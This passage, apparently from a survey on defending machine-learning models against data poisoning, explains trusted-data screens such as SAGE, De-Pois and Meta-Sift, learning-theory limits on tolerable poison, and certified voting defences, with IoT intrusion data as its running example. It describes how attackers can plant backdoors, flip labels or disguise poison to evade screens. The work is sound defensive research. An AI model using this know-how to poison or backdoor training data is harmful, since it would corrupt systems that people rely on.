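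Testing records in groups takes less computation and makes the damage easier to see. In *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2017), Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues group the data by its recorded origin (provenance), such as the device that sent it. For each device, the defender trains one model on all the untrusted data and another on everything except that device's records. If the second model does better on the trusted set, the defender removes the device's data. This takes a couple of trainings per device instead of at least one per record. The method relies on origin records that an attacker can't forge, and on the attacker controlling only some of the devices.

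The team simulated IoT devices that each sent either all poison or all clean data, and compared the method with a calibrated version of RONI. The table gives the accuracy of the final model on a synthetic two-class problem, with 50 records per device. Random guessing scores 50%.

| Compromised devices | Clean-to-poisoned ratio | No defence | RONI | Testing by device | All poison removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
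| 10% | 9 to 1 | 85.8% | 89.0% | 83.4% | 93.1% |
| 20% | 4 to 1 | 62.1% | 65.9% | 72.8% | 93.0% |
| 30% | 2.3 to 1 | 50.2% | 50.6% | 73.0% | 92.6% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 92.5% |
| 70% | 0.4 to 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 56.3% | 91.4% |

Testing by device helped most when there was a lot of poison. With one device in ten compromised, it did worse than no defence, probably because the rule has no safety margin, so if accuracy happens to rise slightly without an honest device's data, the defender discards everything that device sent. Baracaldo and colleagues warn that such mistakes do more harm when each device contributes many records. The results were also erratic. The score was higher with 50% of devices compromised than with 30%, and in a separate run with 100 records per device, neither method helped once half the devices were compromised.

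### Comparing the data with trusted examples

A defender can also skip the retraining and ask whether a record resembles the trusted ones. With few trusted examples, the difficulty is to know how much clean data normally varies. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *De-Pois*, deal with this by manufacturing more data. De-Pois works in three steps:

1. A generative network learns from the trusted examples and produces synthetic ones, until trusted and synthetic data together match the size of the training set.
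2. A second pair of networks trains on this enlarged set. One of the pair, which the authors call the mimic model, learns to give high scores to examples that look like clean data.
3. The defender computes the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of the scores on the enlarged set, then removes any suspect record that scores below *μ* − 1.96*σ*.

For CIFAR-10, the mean was −0.573 and the standard deviation 0.211, which put the cut-off at −0.986. If the scores of clean data follow a bell curve, about 2.5% of clean records fall below a cut-off set this way. The poison doesn't affect *μ* or *σ*, so the false removal rate stays the same however much poison there is. With the three-sigma rule on contaminated data, that rate can change with the amount of poison.

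Chen and colleagues tested De-Pois on four kinds of attack and report an average accuracy and F1 above 0.9. Accuracy here is the share of records that the screen sorts correctly into clean and poisoned, and F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). A poor screen can score well on both when most of the data is clean. The team's standard poisoning rate of 20% is a share of the clean data, so there are five clean records per poisoned one. On test data with that mix, a screen that removed nothing would have an accuracy of 0.83, and an F1 of 0.91 if clean records count as the positive class. On house-price data, De-Pois scored 0.84 and 0.91, which under these assumptions would mean that it caught very little. It did better on flipped labels, with 0.93 and 0.95.

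SAGE, the 2026 method of Han and colleagues, uses verified poison as well as verified clean data. Their argument is that an inspection careful enough to certify clean examples will also turn up some poisoned ones, and these show where in the data the attack is concentrated. A network trained on a separate image collection, CIFAR-100, turns each image into 256 numbers, so that images of the same class end up close together. SAGE then compares each suspect image with every verified one and computes

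*ĝ* = Σ exp(*τs*ⱼ)*g*ⱼ / Σ exp(*τs*ⱼ).

Here *s*ⱼ is the cosine similarity between the suspect image and verified example *j*, at most 1, and *g*ⱼ is 1 if that example is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The scale *τ* controls how much more weight the closest examples get. The result, *ĝ*, is the weighted share of verified examples that are poisoned, and the defender removes the suspect image if it is 0.5 or more.

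Suppose there are three verified examples: a poisoned one with similarity 0.9 to the suspect image, and two clean ones with similarities 0.7 and 0.6. With *τ* = 13, the weights are 1, 0.074 and 0.020 after dividing each by the largest. This gives *ĝ* = 1/1.094 = 0.91, so the screen removes the image.

The standard verified set for CIFAR-10 has 20 clean images, two per class, and two poisoned ones. An image equally similar to all 22 gets *ĝ* = 2/22 = 0.09 and stays. If an image is equally similar to all the clean images and equally similar to both poisoned ones, its similarity to the poisoned ones must be higher by ln(10)/*τ* for it to be removed, or 0.18 at *τ* = 13. Han and colleagues give *τ* as about 13 in one place and 3.5 in another. At 3.5, the required gap would be 0.66. Adding verified clean images without adding poisoned ones also widens the gap, so a larger clean set doesn't automatically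 catch more poison.

The main test used 500 clean-label poisons among 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, a clean-to-poisoned ratio of 99 to 1. The three attacks needed no trigger, and each aimed to make the model misclassify one chosen image. Across all attack strengths, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average and removed 1.5 to 2.0% of the data. Of the images it removed, 35 to 51% were clean. The attacks then succeeded in at most 5% of trials, compared with up to 100% without a defence. In one setting, SAGE removed about 900 images, which raised the clean-to-poisoned ratio to about 2,500 to 1. Yang and colleagues' filter, which uses no trusted data, reached the same attack success rate in that setting by removing about 20,000 images.

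SAGE was less effective against backdoors. It cut the success rate of one called Narcissus from 91% to 13%, but three others, which started at 90 to 94%, still worked 27%, 34% and 46% of the time. Another method cut those three to 10% or less, but left the model with only 46 to 55% accuracy on clean images, compared with 94 to 95% with SAGE. Although SAGE found only 126 of 250 poisons on Tiny ImageNet, a larger and more varied image set, the attack's success rate fell from 30% to 10%.

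Han and colleagues did not test an attacker who plans for SAGE. They suggest that such an attacker could make the poisoned images less similar to one another, so that the two verified images no longer represent the rest. This might weaken each poison, but nobody has measured by how much. Han and colleagues also say that data other than images would need a separate evaluation. For IoT traffic, a defender would first need another way to measure meaningful similarity between rows of packet counts and port numbers.

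In federated learning, the server receives model updates from devices, not their training records. In *A Data-Driven Defense against Edge-case Model Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning*, Purohit, Das and colleagues (2023) give the server a small defence set of clean and possibly poisoned examples, only a few of which are known to be clean. The administrator can create the poisoned examples by guessing what an attacker might try. One network learns which examples are poisoned, and another weights each device's update based on the updated model's errors on the clean and poisoned examples and its distance from the shared model. Attacks succeeded at most about 15% of the time, compared with at least 27% under the other defences tested.

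### How large the trusted set must be

The requirements vary enormously.

| Method and data | Trusted examples | Untrusted data |
|---|---|---|
| Testing by device, synthetic data | 120 to help at all, 280 to come close to perfect | 1,000 points |
| Testing by device, handwritten digits | 90 to help, 150 to come close to perfect | 120 images |
| De-Pois, CIFAR-10 | 10,000 by default | 40,000 images |
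| SAGE, CIFAR-10 | 20 clean and 2 poisoned | 49,978 images |

The digits experiment needed 150 trusted examples to screen 120 suspect ones, of which only 100 were clean. A defender with that many trusted digits could train on them and ignore the suspect data. The experiment shows that the mechanism works, but not that it would be worth using at that scale.

De-Pois assumes by default that 20% of the training set is trusted. When Chen and colleagues reduced this share from 5% to 0.5%, average accuracy and F1 fell from about 0.9 to 0.7. That average covers datasets of very different sizes, so 0.5% is 250 images in CIFAR-10, about five houses in the house-price data, and three records in the small set used for label flipping. Three records can hardly describe two classes, regardless of the size of the full dataset. Similarly, in the thermometer example, the error in the trusted average depends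 on how many readings somebody has verified, and adding a million unverified readings doesn't change it.

The classes that the trusted examples cover matter, as well as the number of examples. De-Pois did worse when the trusted images came from only some of the ten classes. With SAGE, drawing the verified clean images at random instead of evenly across classes led to roughly ten times as many wrongly removed images, and the defender needed about five verified poisons instead of two to find most of the other poisons. This could be a problem for intrusion data, where a random sample of a few dozen records may contain no example of a rare attack. The screen would then have no clean reference for that attack and might remove genuine records of it.

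Assembling SAGE's set of 22 verified images also requires inspecting many more than 22. At a poisoning rate of 1%, a defender who picks images at random has to inspect about 200 to find two poisoned ones, and at 0.01%, about 20,000. Such a small set is realistic mainly after an incident, when investigators already have some of the poisoned images.

### How clean the trusted set must be

Zeng and colleagues tested five defences that depend on trusted data. One was the frequency detector, the image screen that a single poisoned reference image ruined. Of the other four, two remove a backdoor from a finished model, one detects models that have a backdoor, and one, MW-Net, trains a model despite flipped labels.

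| Defence | Poisoned share of the trusted set | Result with a clean set | Result with a contaminated set | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector: poison caught | 1 of 100 (1%) | 99.95% | 3.11% | 50%, random deletion |
| MNTD: AUROC for spotting backdoored models | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 0.999 | 0.628 | 0.5, guessing |
| Neural Cleanse: backdoor success after removal | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 18.8% | 62.7% | 97.4%, no defence |
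| I-BAU: backdoor success after removal | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 12.6% | 81.8% | 97.4%, no defence |
| MW-Net: accuracy of the trained model | 20 of 100 (20%) | 91.2% | 81.8% | 70.0%, no defence |

Zeng and colleagues summarise this as a dramatic decline with less than 1% poison, and Han and colleagues repeat that all five defences collapse below 1%. The measurements support a narrower claim, because only I-BAU was tested with less than 1%. With 20%, MW-Net still did 12 points better than using no defence, even though its trusted set was then as contaminated as the training data, which also had 20% of its labels flipped. Sensitivity to contamination therefore depends a great deal on the defence. De-Pois falls in between: its accuracy and F1 dropped by about 10% once some poison entered the trusted set, then stayed fairly steady until the poisoned share passed 20%.

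Contamination is especially misleading when the trusted set serves as the test, as in RONI. Baracaldo and colleagues simulated a source that had poisoned both the training and the test data. Removing its training records moved the model's boundary almost to the correct position, but measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78% because the model's predictions now conflicted with the poisoned test records. Removing the source's records from both sets raised accuracy to 93%. The team based a second version of its method on removing records from both sets. This version needs no trusted data but requires the source of every record.

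Whether people can supply a clean enough set depends on the attack. Zeng and colleagues made 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, each with 10% poison from a different attack. Each of 48 annotators from three labelling companies inspected one set and judged whether every image was clean and matched its label. They missed 8.33% of the flipped labels, about 11% of the poison that changed both label and features, and over 86% of the poison that changed only features. Flagging images at random at the poisoning rate would miss about 90%. The annotators also rejected 9% of the clean images.

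According to the formula for a screen's effect on the ratio, such an inspection raises the clean-to-poisoned ratio from 9:1 to about 98:1 for flipped labels, so about 1% of the approved images are still poisoned. For feature changes, it raises the ratio only to about 9.5:1. If a share *p* of the approved images is poisoned, the chance that a random selection of *m* of them contains no poison is (1 − *p*)ᵐ.

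| Size of the trusted set | Chance of no poison, flipped labels | Chance of no poison, changed features |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 14% |
| 100 | 36% | under 0.01% |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | practically none |

Small trusted sets are therefore much easier to keep clean, which favours methods like SAGE. But a single mistake matters more in a small set. One poisoned image among SAGE's 20 would make up 5% of the set, and Han and colleagues did not test what effect that would have.

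### Picking a clean subset out of poisoned data

If people can't find a clean set by inspection, software might be able to select one. This is easier than finding all the poison, because the defender can set aside every doubtful example and keep only the safest few. Even so, Zeng and colleagues found that existing scoring methods often did worse than random selection. One method treats examples that a model learns quickly as poison, which suits many backdoors. But models learn wrong labels slowly, so when 20% of the labels were flipped at random, about 90% of the images that the method selected as clean had flipped labels.

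Their own method, Meta-Sift, starts from the observation that a model trained only on clean data makes large errors on poisoned data. It therefore looks for a way to split the data into a part *B* for training and a remainder for testing, such that the loss on the remainder is as high as possible:

choose *B* to maximise Σ *L*(*θ*(*B*), *z*ᵢ), summed over all examples *z*ᵢ outside *B*,

where *θ*(*B*) is the model trained on *B* and *L* is its loss. If poison is in the minority, the best split should put the clean data in *B* and the poison outside.

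Trying every split is impossible, so Meta-Sift gives each example a weight between 0 and 1. It first trains on all the data for one pass. During a second pass, a small network sets each example's weight from its loss, and Meta-Sift adjusts this network and the main model in turn. It repeats the process from several random starts (five in the main tests), scores randomly cropped, rotated or blurred copies of the images, and averages the weights. The examples with the highest average weight in each class form the clean subset.

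Zeng and colleagues used Meta-Sift to select 1,000 images from each of several data sets under up to 12 attacks, and the selection contained no poison in any setting where the attack worked. This held on CIFAR-10 even with 40% poison. At 50%, between 12% and 32% of the selected images were poisoned, depending on the attack, so Meta-Sift, like the median, needs a clean majority. An attacker who knew the method tried two ways of disguising the poison, and neither got any into the selection.

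The images Meta-Sift selected worked about as well as verified clean ones. Against a standard backdoor, the frequency detector caught 88.5% of the poison with Meta-Sift's subset and 89.3% with a clean set, but only 44.9% with a random sample of the poisoned dataset. The subset is still only presumed clean, and the tests covered only images. Meta-Sift could also reliably pick out only about 5% of the data, which is too little to train a good model on directly.

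Meta-Sift's ranking is much less useful for removing poison than for selecting clean data. When Han and colleagues discarded the 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that it ranked lowest, they removed at most 105 of the 500 poisons on average.

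## What theory says about how far clean data must outnumber poison

None of the screens above reliably catches all the poison, so some may remain in the training data. Learning theory sets limits on the accuracy that a learning algorithm can guarantee on such data, and they depend mostly on how much freedom the attacker has. If labels flip at random, correct labels only need to be in the majority, provided there is enough data. If an attacker designs every poisoned example to do the most harm, no learning algorithm can guarantee an error of 1% unless clean examples outnumber poisoned ones by more than 100 to 1. Error is the share of new, untouched inputs that the trained model gets wrong.

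### Random label flips

Take all the traffic with a particular set of features, and suppose that a share *q* of it is really attack traffic. Each label then flips with probability *p*, independently of everything else. A record ends up labelled "attack" if it was an attack and kept its label, or if it was normal and lost it:

observed share = (1 − *p*)*q* + *p*(1 − *q*) = *p* + (1 − 2*p*)*q*

A textbook chapter, *Learning in the Presence of Noise*, derives the same expression. The observed share is one half when *q* is one half, and it rises with *q* as long as *p* is below one half. The flips therefore don't change which label is more common, and the best decision boundary stays where it was. With *p* = 0.3, traffic that is 80% attack looks 62% attack, and traffic that is 20% attack looks 38% attack. In principle, any clean-to-poisoned ratio above 1 to 1 is enough. At exactly 1 to 1, the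 labels are random and carry no information.

The flips do reduce the contrast. In this example, a gap of 60 percentage points shrinks to 24, which is a factor of 1 − 2*p*. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, worked out how much extra data makes up for that. Their learner has a list of *M* candidate rules and picks the one that disagrees with the fewest training labels. The true rule disagrees with a share *p* of them. A rule with error *a* disagrees with a share *p* + *a*(1 − 2*p*), so the learner has to detect a difference of *a*(1 − 2*p*). The number of examples needed to detect a difference grows with one over its square, and

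2 ln(2*M*/*δ*) / (*a*²(1 − 2*p*)²)

examples are enough to get an error of at most *a* with probability 1 − *δ*. The flips therefore multiply the data requirement by 1/(1 − 2*p*)², which is 1.2 at 5%, 6.3 at 30% and 100 at 45%.

With a million candidate rules, a target error of 5% and 99% confidence, the formula gives about 15,300 examples without flips, 18,900 at a flip rate of 5% and 95,600 at 30%. The training portion of ToN_IoT has 322,730 examples. A real detector chooses among far more than a million rules, but the formula uses only the logarithm of that number, so a trillion rules would raise the figure for a 30% flip rate to about 165,000.

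The learner doesn't need the flip rate *p* in advance, unlike some of the screens above. The true rule is expected to disagree with the labels at rate *p*, and no other rule is expected to disagree less often, so the lowest disagreement rate on the list estimates *p*. Angluin and Laird's procedure starts with a guessed upper bound of 1/4 on *p*. If the lowest disagreement rate isn't clearly below that bound, the procedure raises the bound to 3/8, then 7/16, and so on, using a larger sample each time.

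These results concern the best available boundary, which some training methods don't find. *Learning in the Presence of Noise* describes a learner that drops a condition from its rule after a single counterexample, so one flipped label can ruin the rule. A learner that relies on proportions over many examples can correct for the flips. One classifier, which works from the average of the labelled examples, needs no correction. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) shows that random flips multiply all its weights by 1 − 2*p*, which leaves every decision unchanged.

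*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) proves that random label flips do no lasting harm to neural networks if the data is unlimited. With ten classes, this holds until 90% of the labels are wrong, because the right label is the most common one until then. The same paper describes AdaBoost, which combines many simple rules, as highly susceptible even to random flips. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) explains that, with unlimited data and a "symmetric" loss function, the best classifier for the flipped data is also the best for the clean data.

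### Flips that are not random

An attacker who flips labels in only one direction moves the detector's decision boundary. If the attacker relabels a share *p* of attack records as "normal" and leaves normal records unchanged, a true attack share of *q* appears in the data as (1 − *p*)*q*. This observed share reaches one half when *q* = 1/(2(1 − *p*)), so at *p* = 0.3 the boundary moves from 50% to 71%. Once the attacker has flipped more than half of the attack records, even pure attack traffic carries mostly normal labels, and a detector that fits the labels as well as possible lets everything through. If attacks make up a tenth of the records, the attacker needs to poison just over 5% of the whole set, which leaves almost 19 clean records for every poisoned one.

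Concentrating the flips on one kind of traffic works the same way. In an example from Angluin and Laird, 10% of the inputs have their labels flipped 60% of the time and the other 90% have theirs flipped 48% of the time, so the true rule disagrees with 49.2% of the labels overall. A rule that gets the small group entirely wrong but is right elsewhere disagrees with only 47.2%, so the learner selects it. The ratio of clean to flipped labels therefore matters within each group of similar records, and an attacker who relabels all the traffic from one port needs only as many flips as that port has records.

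Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, showed that learners also tolerate much less random contamination when they see only one class, as in systems like DÏoT that learn what normal traffic looks like. An attack record that slips into the training data looks like a rare kind of normal traffic, and no labelled attacks contradict it. Suppose the rule for normal traffic is a list of conditions on *n* yes-or-no features, all of which must hold. To guarantee an error of at most *a* with high probability, the contamination rate has to be below *a*/(*n* − 1). For 43 features and an error of 10%, that is 0.24%, or more than 400 clean records for each contaminated one.

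### Poison designed to do the most harm

Kearns and Li's main result covers learners that see both classes and an attacker who can do more than flip labels. Each training example is clean with probability 1 − *e*. Otherwise the attacker supplies it, with any features and any label. Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee an error of *a* unless

*e* < *a*/(1 + *a*).

Solving for *a* gives a lowest guaranteed error of *e*/(1 − *e*), which is the number of poisoned examples per clean one. Clean examples must therefore outnumber poisoned ones by more than 1/*a* to 1, or more than 10 to 1 for an error of 10%, 20 to 1 for 5% and 100 to 1 for 1%.

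| Poisoning rate | Clean-to-poisoned ratio | Random flips: data needed, relative to none | Worst-case poison: lowest error a learner can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 to 1 | 1.04 times | 1.0% |
| 5% | 19 to 1 | 1.2 times | 5.3% |
| 10% | 9 to 1 | 1.6 times | 11.1% |
| 20% | 4 to 1 | 2.8 times | 25.0% |
| 30% | 2.3 to 1 | 6.3 times | 42.9% |

The proof constructs two situations that look identical to the learner. In a simplified version, there are 1,000 clean records, 50 of which come from port 23, and nothing in the other 950 shows whether port-23 traffic is an attack. If it is, the 50 clean records are labeled "attack", and the attacker adds 50 copies labeled "normal". If it isn't, the clean records are labeled "normal" and the attacker's copies "attack". Either way, the learner sees 50 port-23 records with each label. Whichever label it chooses, in one of the two situations it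 is wrong about all port-23 traffic, which is 5% of all traffic. The attacker needed one poisoned record for every 20 clean ones. Collecting more data from the same sources doesn't help, because it multiplies all these numbers equally.

The bound describes a worst case. The attacker knows the true rule, the distribution of the clean data and the learner's internal state, and has unlimited computing power. The data are also the worst possible, in that one kind of traffic makes up exactly the share the attack needs and the learner can't judge it from anything else. On real traffic, port 23 may resemble other ports closely enough for the learner to work out the answer. The bound holds even if the learner has unlimited computing power and data. The bound therefore limits what anyone can promise for all data sets, and a particular detector may do much better at the same poisoning rate. The detector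 may also do worse, since ordinary training isn't designed for this attacker. Kearns and Li require low error on each class separately, so their limit applies to whichever is higher, the share of attacks missed or the share of normal traffic flagged.

Learning takes a great deal of data when the poisoning rate is close to the limit. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* shows that a learner needs at least on the order of *a*/*Δ*² + *d*/*Δ* examples, where *Δ* is the distance between the poisoning rate and Kearns and Li's limit, and *d* measures how flexible the set of rules is. For an error of 5%, the limit is 4.76%, so raising the poisoning rate from 4% to 4.7% multiplies the first term by about 150.

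A learner can halve the worst-case error by answering at random when the evidence is evenly split. In the port-23 example, a detector that flags a random half of that traffic is wrong about half of it in both situations, so its error is 2.5% instead of 5%. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) proves that this works in general. The lowest error for a randomised classifier is half of *e*/(1 − *e*), and an algorithm can get as close to that as required with a reasonable amount of data. A classifier that gives fixed answers can do about as well unless the same input occurs many times in the data, which is common in sensor data.

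The limits also depend on whether the attacker can add records or tamper with existing ones. Blanc gives the lowest possible errors for three kinds of attacker.

| What the attacker can do | Lowest error, fixed answers | Lowest error, random answers | At 5% poison | At 30% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply arbitrary examples | *e*/(1 − *e*) | half of *e*/(1 − *e*) | 5.3% or 2.6% | 43% or 21% |
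| Choose clean examples and flip their labels | 2*e* | *e* | 10% or 5% | 60% or 30% |
| Choose clean examples and replace them | 2*e* | 1.5*e* | 10% or 7.5% | 60% or 45% |

Tampering does about twice the damage because each change removes a correct record as well as adding a false one. If 100 of 1,000 records come from port 23, flipping the labels on 50 of them leaves an even split, and the learner risks being wrong about 10% of the traffic. A defender with a trustworthy sample of ordinary traffic, even an unlabeled one, can reduce the last entry from 1.5*e* to *e*, because they can use the sample to see which inputs have become suspiciously common. This is a rare case in which trusted data helps without verified labels.

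### When clean data is in the minority

All these limits become useless as poison approaches half of the data. At one half, no method can work from the data alone. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, explain why with a case in which the attacker's fake data has the same distribution as the real data, but shifted. If half of the thermometer readings cluster around 20 degrees and half around 40, with the same spread, nothing in them shows which half is real. Statisticians call this limit the breakdown point, and the median's failure at one half, described earlier, is an example.

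However, the defender still knows that the answer is either about 20 or about 40. Charikar and colleagues developed this idea, called list-decodable learning, in which the learner returns a short list of answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be accurate. Say that only 20% of the readings are clean and the attacker has placed the rest in four equal groups around 5, 30, 40 and 60 degrees. The learner lists all five centres. The list stays short because each candidate needs the support of a fifth of the data, so there can be only about five. As with the distance screens, fake readings close to the real ones can't shift the average much, and those further away form a separate group.

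Charikar and colleagues proved that if a share *c* of the data is clean, with *c* at most one half, one answer on the list lies within about *σ*/√*c* of the true average, where *σ* measures the spread of the clean data. At *c* = 0.2 that is about 2.2*σ*, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The method also covers other kinds of learning that minimise an average loss.

To pick the right answer from the list, the defender needs a few trusted examples. Charikar and colleagues call this the semi-verified model. In the thermometer case, one verified reading of 21 degrees is enough. The chance that a wrong candidate fits the trusted examples better than the right one falls exponentially with the number of examples. The number needed is therefore proportional to log *m* for a list of *m* candidates, so squaring the length of the list only doubles the number of examples. This assumes that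 the trusted examples are clean, which is hard to ensure in practice, as the inspection experiments showed.

Until recently, even the best answer on such a list was rather inaccurate. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, studied data that follow a bell curve with the same known spread in every direction. Earlier efficient methods left an error that grew as the clean share shrank, and for short lists that was unavoidable. The new result achieves any desired accuracy in exchange for a longer list. To get within *h* standard deviations of the true average, the list needs about

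exp(*K* ln²(1/*c*)/*h*²)

candidates, where *K* is a constant. A matching lower bound shows that no method can do with a fundamentally shorter list. The length doesn't depend on the number of features, so the number of trusted examples doesn't either, whereas averaging trusted examples alone takes more of them the more features there are.

The list can still be extremely long. If the unspecified constant is 1 and 25% of the data is clean, an accuracy of half a standard deviation requires about 2,200 candidates, and an accuracy of a tenth of a standard deviation requires about 10⁸³. Halving the error also requires 16 times as many trusted examples. So although the advance settles what is possible for one well-behaved kind of data, it is far from being a tool for cleaning network traffic.

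Knowing which records share a source helps more. Zeng and Shen (2023), in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, study data in which several workers from a crowd label each item. Up to, say, 80% of the crowd may be working for the attacker. If only 20% are honest, the theorem requires each honest worker to be wrong less than 1.25% of the time on any item. A wrong answer can then get at most about 80% of the votes, so any answer with a larger share is right. If no answer reaches that share, the defender asks a trusted expert for the correct answer and removes the workers who got it wrong. The number of questions to the expert doesn't grow with the size of the data set.

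Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, found an even lower threshold in a related setting, where each source answers several yes-or-no questions. With *k* answers per source and no honest mistakes, the honest share only has to exceed 1/2ᵏ. That is one half for one answer and 1/1,024 for ten, so with ten answers the dishonest sources can outnumber the honest ones by almost 1,023 to 1. With two answers there are four possible patterns, and if more than a quarter of the sources are honest, the true pattern appears more than a quarter of the time. At least one other pattern must then appear less than a quarter of the time, so the defender can rule it out. Combining many such exclusions leaves only a few possibilities, and the defender can choose between them using a fixed number of verified answers. No lower threshold is possible, but the method needs on the order of 10²⁰ sources for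 100 questions and ten answers each.

### Harder tasks tolerate less poison

The bounds so far don't account for how many examples a task needs, though some tasks need ten and others a million. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose that if the most data-efficient learner needs *n* clean examples to predict accurately, no defence for a training set of *N* examples can tolerate more than on the order of *N*/*n* poisoned ones. Clean examples would then have to outnumber poisoned ones by roughly *n* to 1. For ToN_IoT's 322,730 training records, the limit would be about 3,200 poisoned records if the task needs 100 clean examples, and about 32 if it needs 10,000, up to an unknown constant factor.

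Intuitively, if the poisoning rate is 1/*n*, then *n* examples drawn at random from the training set will include about one poisoned example. The attacker in the conjecture knows the distribution of the clean data and can both insert and remove examples to spoil the prediction for one particular input. The amount of poison needed can therefore differ between inputs, and it is smaller for inputs that are harder to classify.

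Wang and colleagues verify the conjecture in two simple cases and offer support for it in a third.

- Matching groups to names. The learner can already sort records perfectly into, say, ten kinds of device traffic and only has to learn which name belongs to which kind. It takes about ten random records to see one from any given kind. In a set of 50,000 records, each kind has 5,000, and an attacker who swaps half the "camera" labels with half the "door lock" labels makes the two indistinguishable. That takes 5,000 changes, or 10% of the set. With 100 kinds, the learner needs about 100 records, and the attacker has to change only 1%.
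- Memorising unrelated items. The label of one input provides no information about any other, so the learner has to have seen the exact input before. With *m* equally common inputs, it needs on the order of *m* clean examples, and poisoning a share of about 1/*m* defeats any defence.
- Separating bell curves. The records of each of *k* classes form a round cloud around an unknown centre. For an input almost equally far from the two nearest centres, the task needs more data, and a smaller share of poison is enough to break any defence.

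In the third case, the proof gives only a minimum for the number of clean examples, so the true requirement could be higher and the match less exact. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) counts only the first two cases as rigorously proved.

All three rest on a comparison between two plausible worlds that call for different answers. If their data differ in a share *v* of examples, the attacker can disguise one world as the other by changing about *vN* examples. The learner needs at least on the order of 1/*v* clean examples to tell them apart. As the worlds become more similar, the learner needs more data and the attacker needs less poison.

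The "at least" in the conjecture matters when the true labels are uncertain. Suppose a certain kind of traffic is an attack 51% of the time. A learner needs about 2,500 clean examples to identify the more common label with 84% confidence, so under the conjecture a set of 10,000 examples should tolerate about four poisoned ones. But that set contains about 5,100 attack labels and 4,900 normal ones, so the attacker has to add 200 false examples to cancel the difference. The gap between the two estimates grows as the split approaches 50%, which makes the *N*/*n* rule too pessimistic for such inputs. The rule fits tasks in which the same input nearly always has the same label.

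The conjecture remains unproved in general. The main refinement, from the 2023 work on linear learners, is that the conjecture concerns attacks on a single input and overestimates how much attacks can reduce general accuracy. If two predictions each take 100 poisoned examples to spoil, they may require different examples, so the same 100 may not spoil both.

Under the conjecture, the ratio of clean data to poison is what matters for a fixed task, since doubling the clean data about doubles the amount of poison that the best defence can tolerate. Earlier theory that Wang and colleagues cite also suggests that a suitable learner can withstand poison if the number of poisoned examples grows more slowly than the data set. A fixed 500 poisoned examples should then stop mattering once the data set is large enough. Ordinary training may not be this robust, because the theory describes the best available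 learner.

Another proof they cite gives an exception. If the attacker's goal already has a reasonable chance of happening without poison, replacing about √*N* examples is enough to bring it about, up to logarithmic factors. For ToN_IoT that is about 570 records, or 0.18%. Random variation between training samples is roughly this large, so the attacker only has to cause a shift that could have happened by chance.

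### Certified protection by voting

One way to approach the *N*/*n* limit is to train many models on separate parts of the data and let them vote. In deep partition aggregation, which Levine and Feizi introduced, a fixed formula computed from each record's own content assigns it to one of the parts. Adding or removing a record therefore affects only one part and changes at most one vote. If the winning class has *v*₁ votes and the runner-up *v*₂, the prediction can't change as long as the number of added and removed records is at most

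(*v*₁ − *v*₂ − *t*)/2,

where *t* is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. The difference is divided by two because one switched vote can take a vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up. Altering an existing record counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion.

For example, splitting the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 into 250 parts gives each model 200 images. If 150 models vote "truck" and 60 vote "car", the prediction is safe against at least 44 added images, or about one poisoned image per 1,100 clean ones. The guarantee holds whatever the added images contain, so an attacker gains nothing by making them resemble clean data.

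With parts of size *n* there are *N*/*n* models, and if most of them are right by a comfortable margin, the attacker must corrupt a fixed share of them. The number of changes the vote can tolerate is therefore proportional to *N*/*n*, which is the best the conjecture allows. Smaller parts mean more votes but weaker models, so the protection depends on how well a model can learn from little data. Wang and colleagues improved this learning by training on altered copies of the images. On CIFAR-10, the models needed half as much data for similar accuracy, and the number of tolerated changes roughly doubled. On GTSRB, a set of traffic signs, they needed a quarter to a third as much, and the number more than tripled.

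The simple formula assumes that one poisoned record is always enough to switch a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) computes a tighter guarantee for attackers who can only change labels. It treats the attack as a knapsack problem, in which the attacker looks for the combination of votes that takes the fewest label changes to switch. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends voting certificates to generated text and to groups of inputs. For a group, it calculates how many predictions are guaranteed to survive when the attacker has one fixed supply of poison for all of them, which is closer to an attack on general accuracy.

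For intrusion detection, splitting the data has a drawback that the certificate doesn't measure. If a rare attack has only 100 records and the data is split into 250 parts, about two-thirds of the models will have no examples of it in their training data. Those models will probably vote "normal", and the certificate will then guarantee only that a limited amount of poison can't change the wrong answer.

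## Experiments that flip labels in IoT intrusion data

In theory, random label flips do a good learner little lasting harm if fewer than half the labels are wrong and there is enough data. In 2020, Dunn and colleagues flipped labels at random in two large collections of network traffic, and the measured accuracy of their detectors fell by about one percentage point for every 1% of labels flipped. This drop may not contradict the theory, because the published figures suggest that most of the detectors were still good and that the labels used to score them were wrong.

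### The 2020 experiment

The first collection, ToN_IoT, has 300,000 normal records and 161,043 attacks. The team kept 30% of them for testing. The second collection, UNSW-NB15, covers conventional network traffic. UNSW, the Australian university that publishes it, supplies a training set of 175,341 records and a test set of 82,332. The training set has 56,000 normal records and 119,341 attacks, according to *Intrusion Detection using Spatial-Temporal features based on Riemannian Manifold* (2021). Attacks make up 35% of ToN_IoT but 68% of the UNSW-NB15 training set, and this difference helps explain the results.

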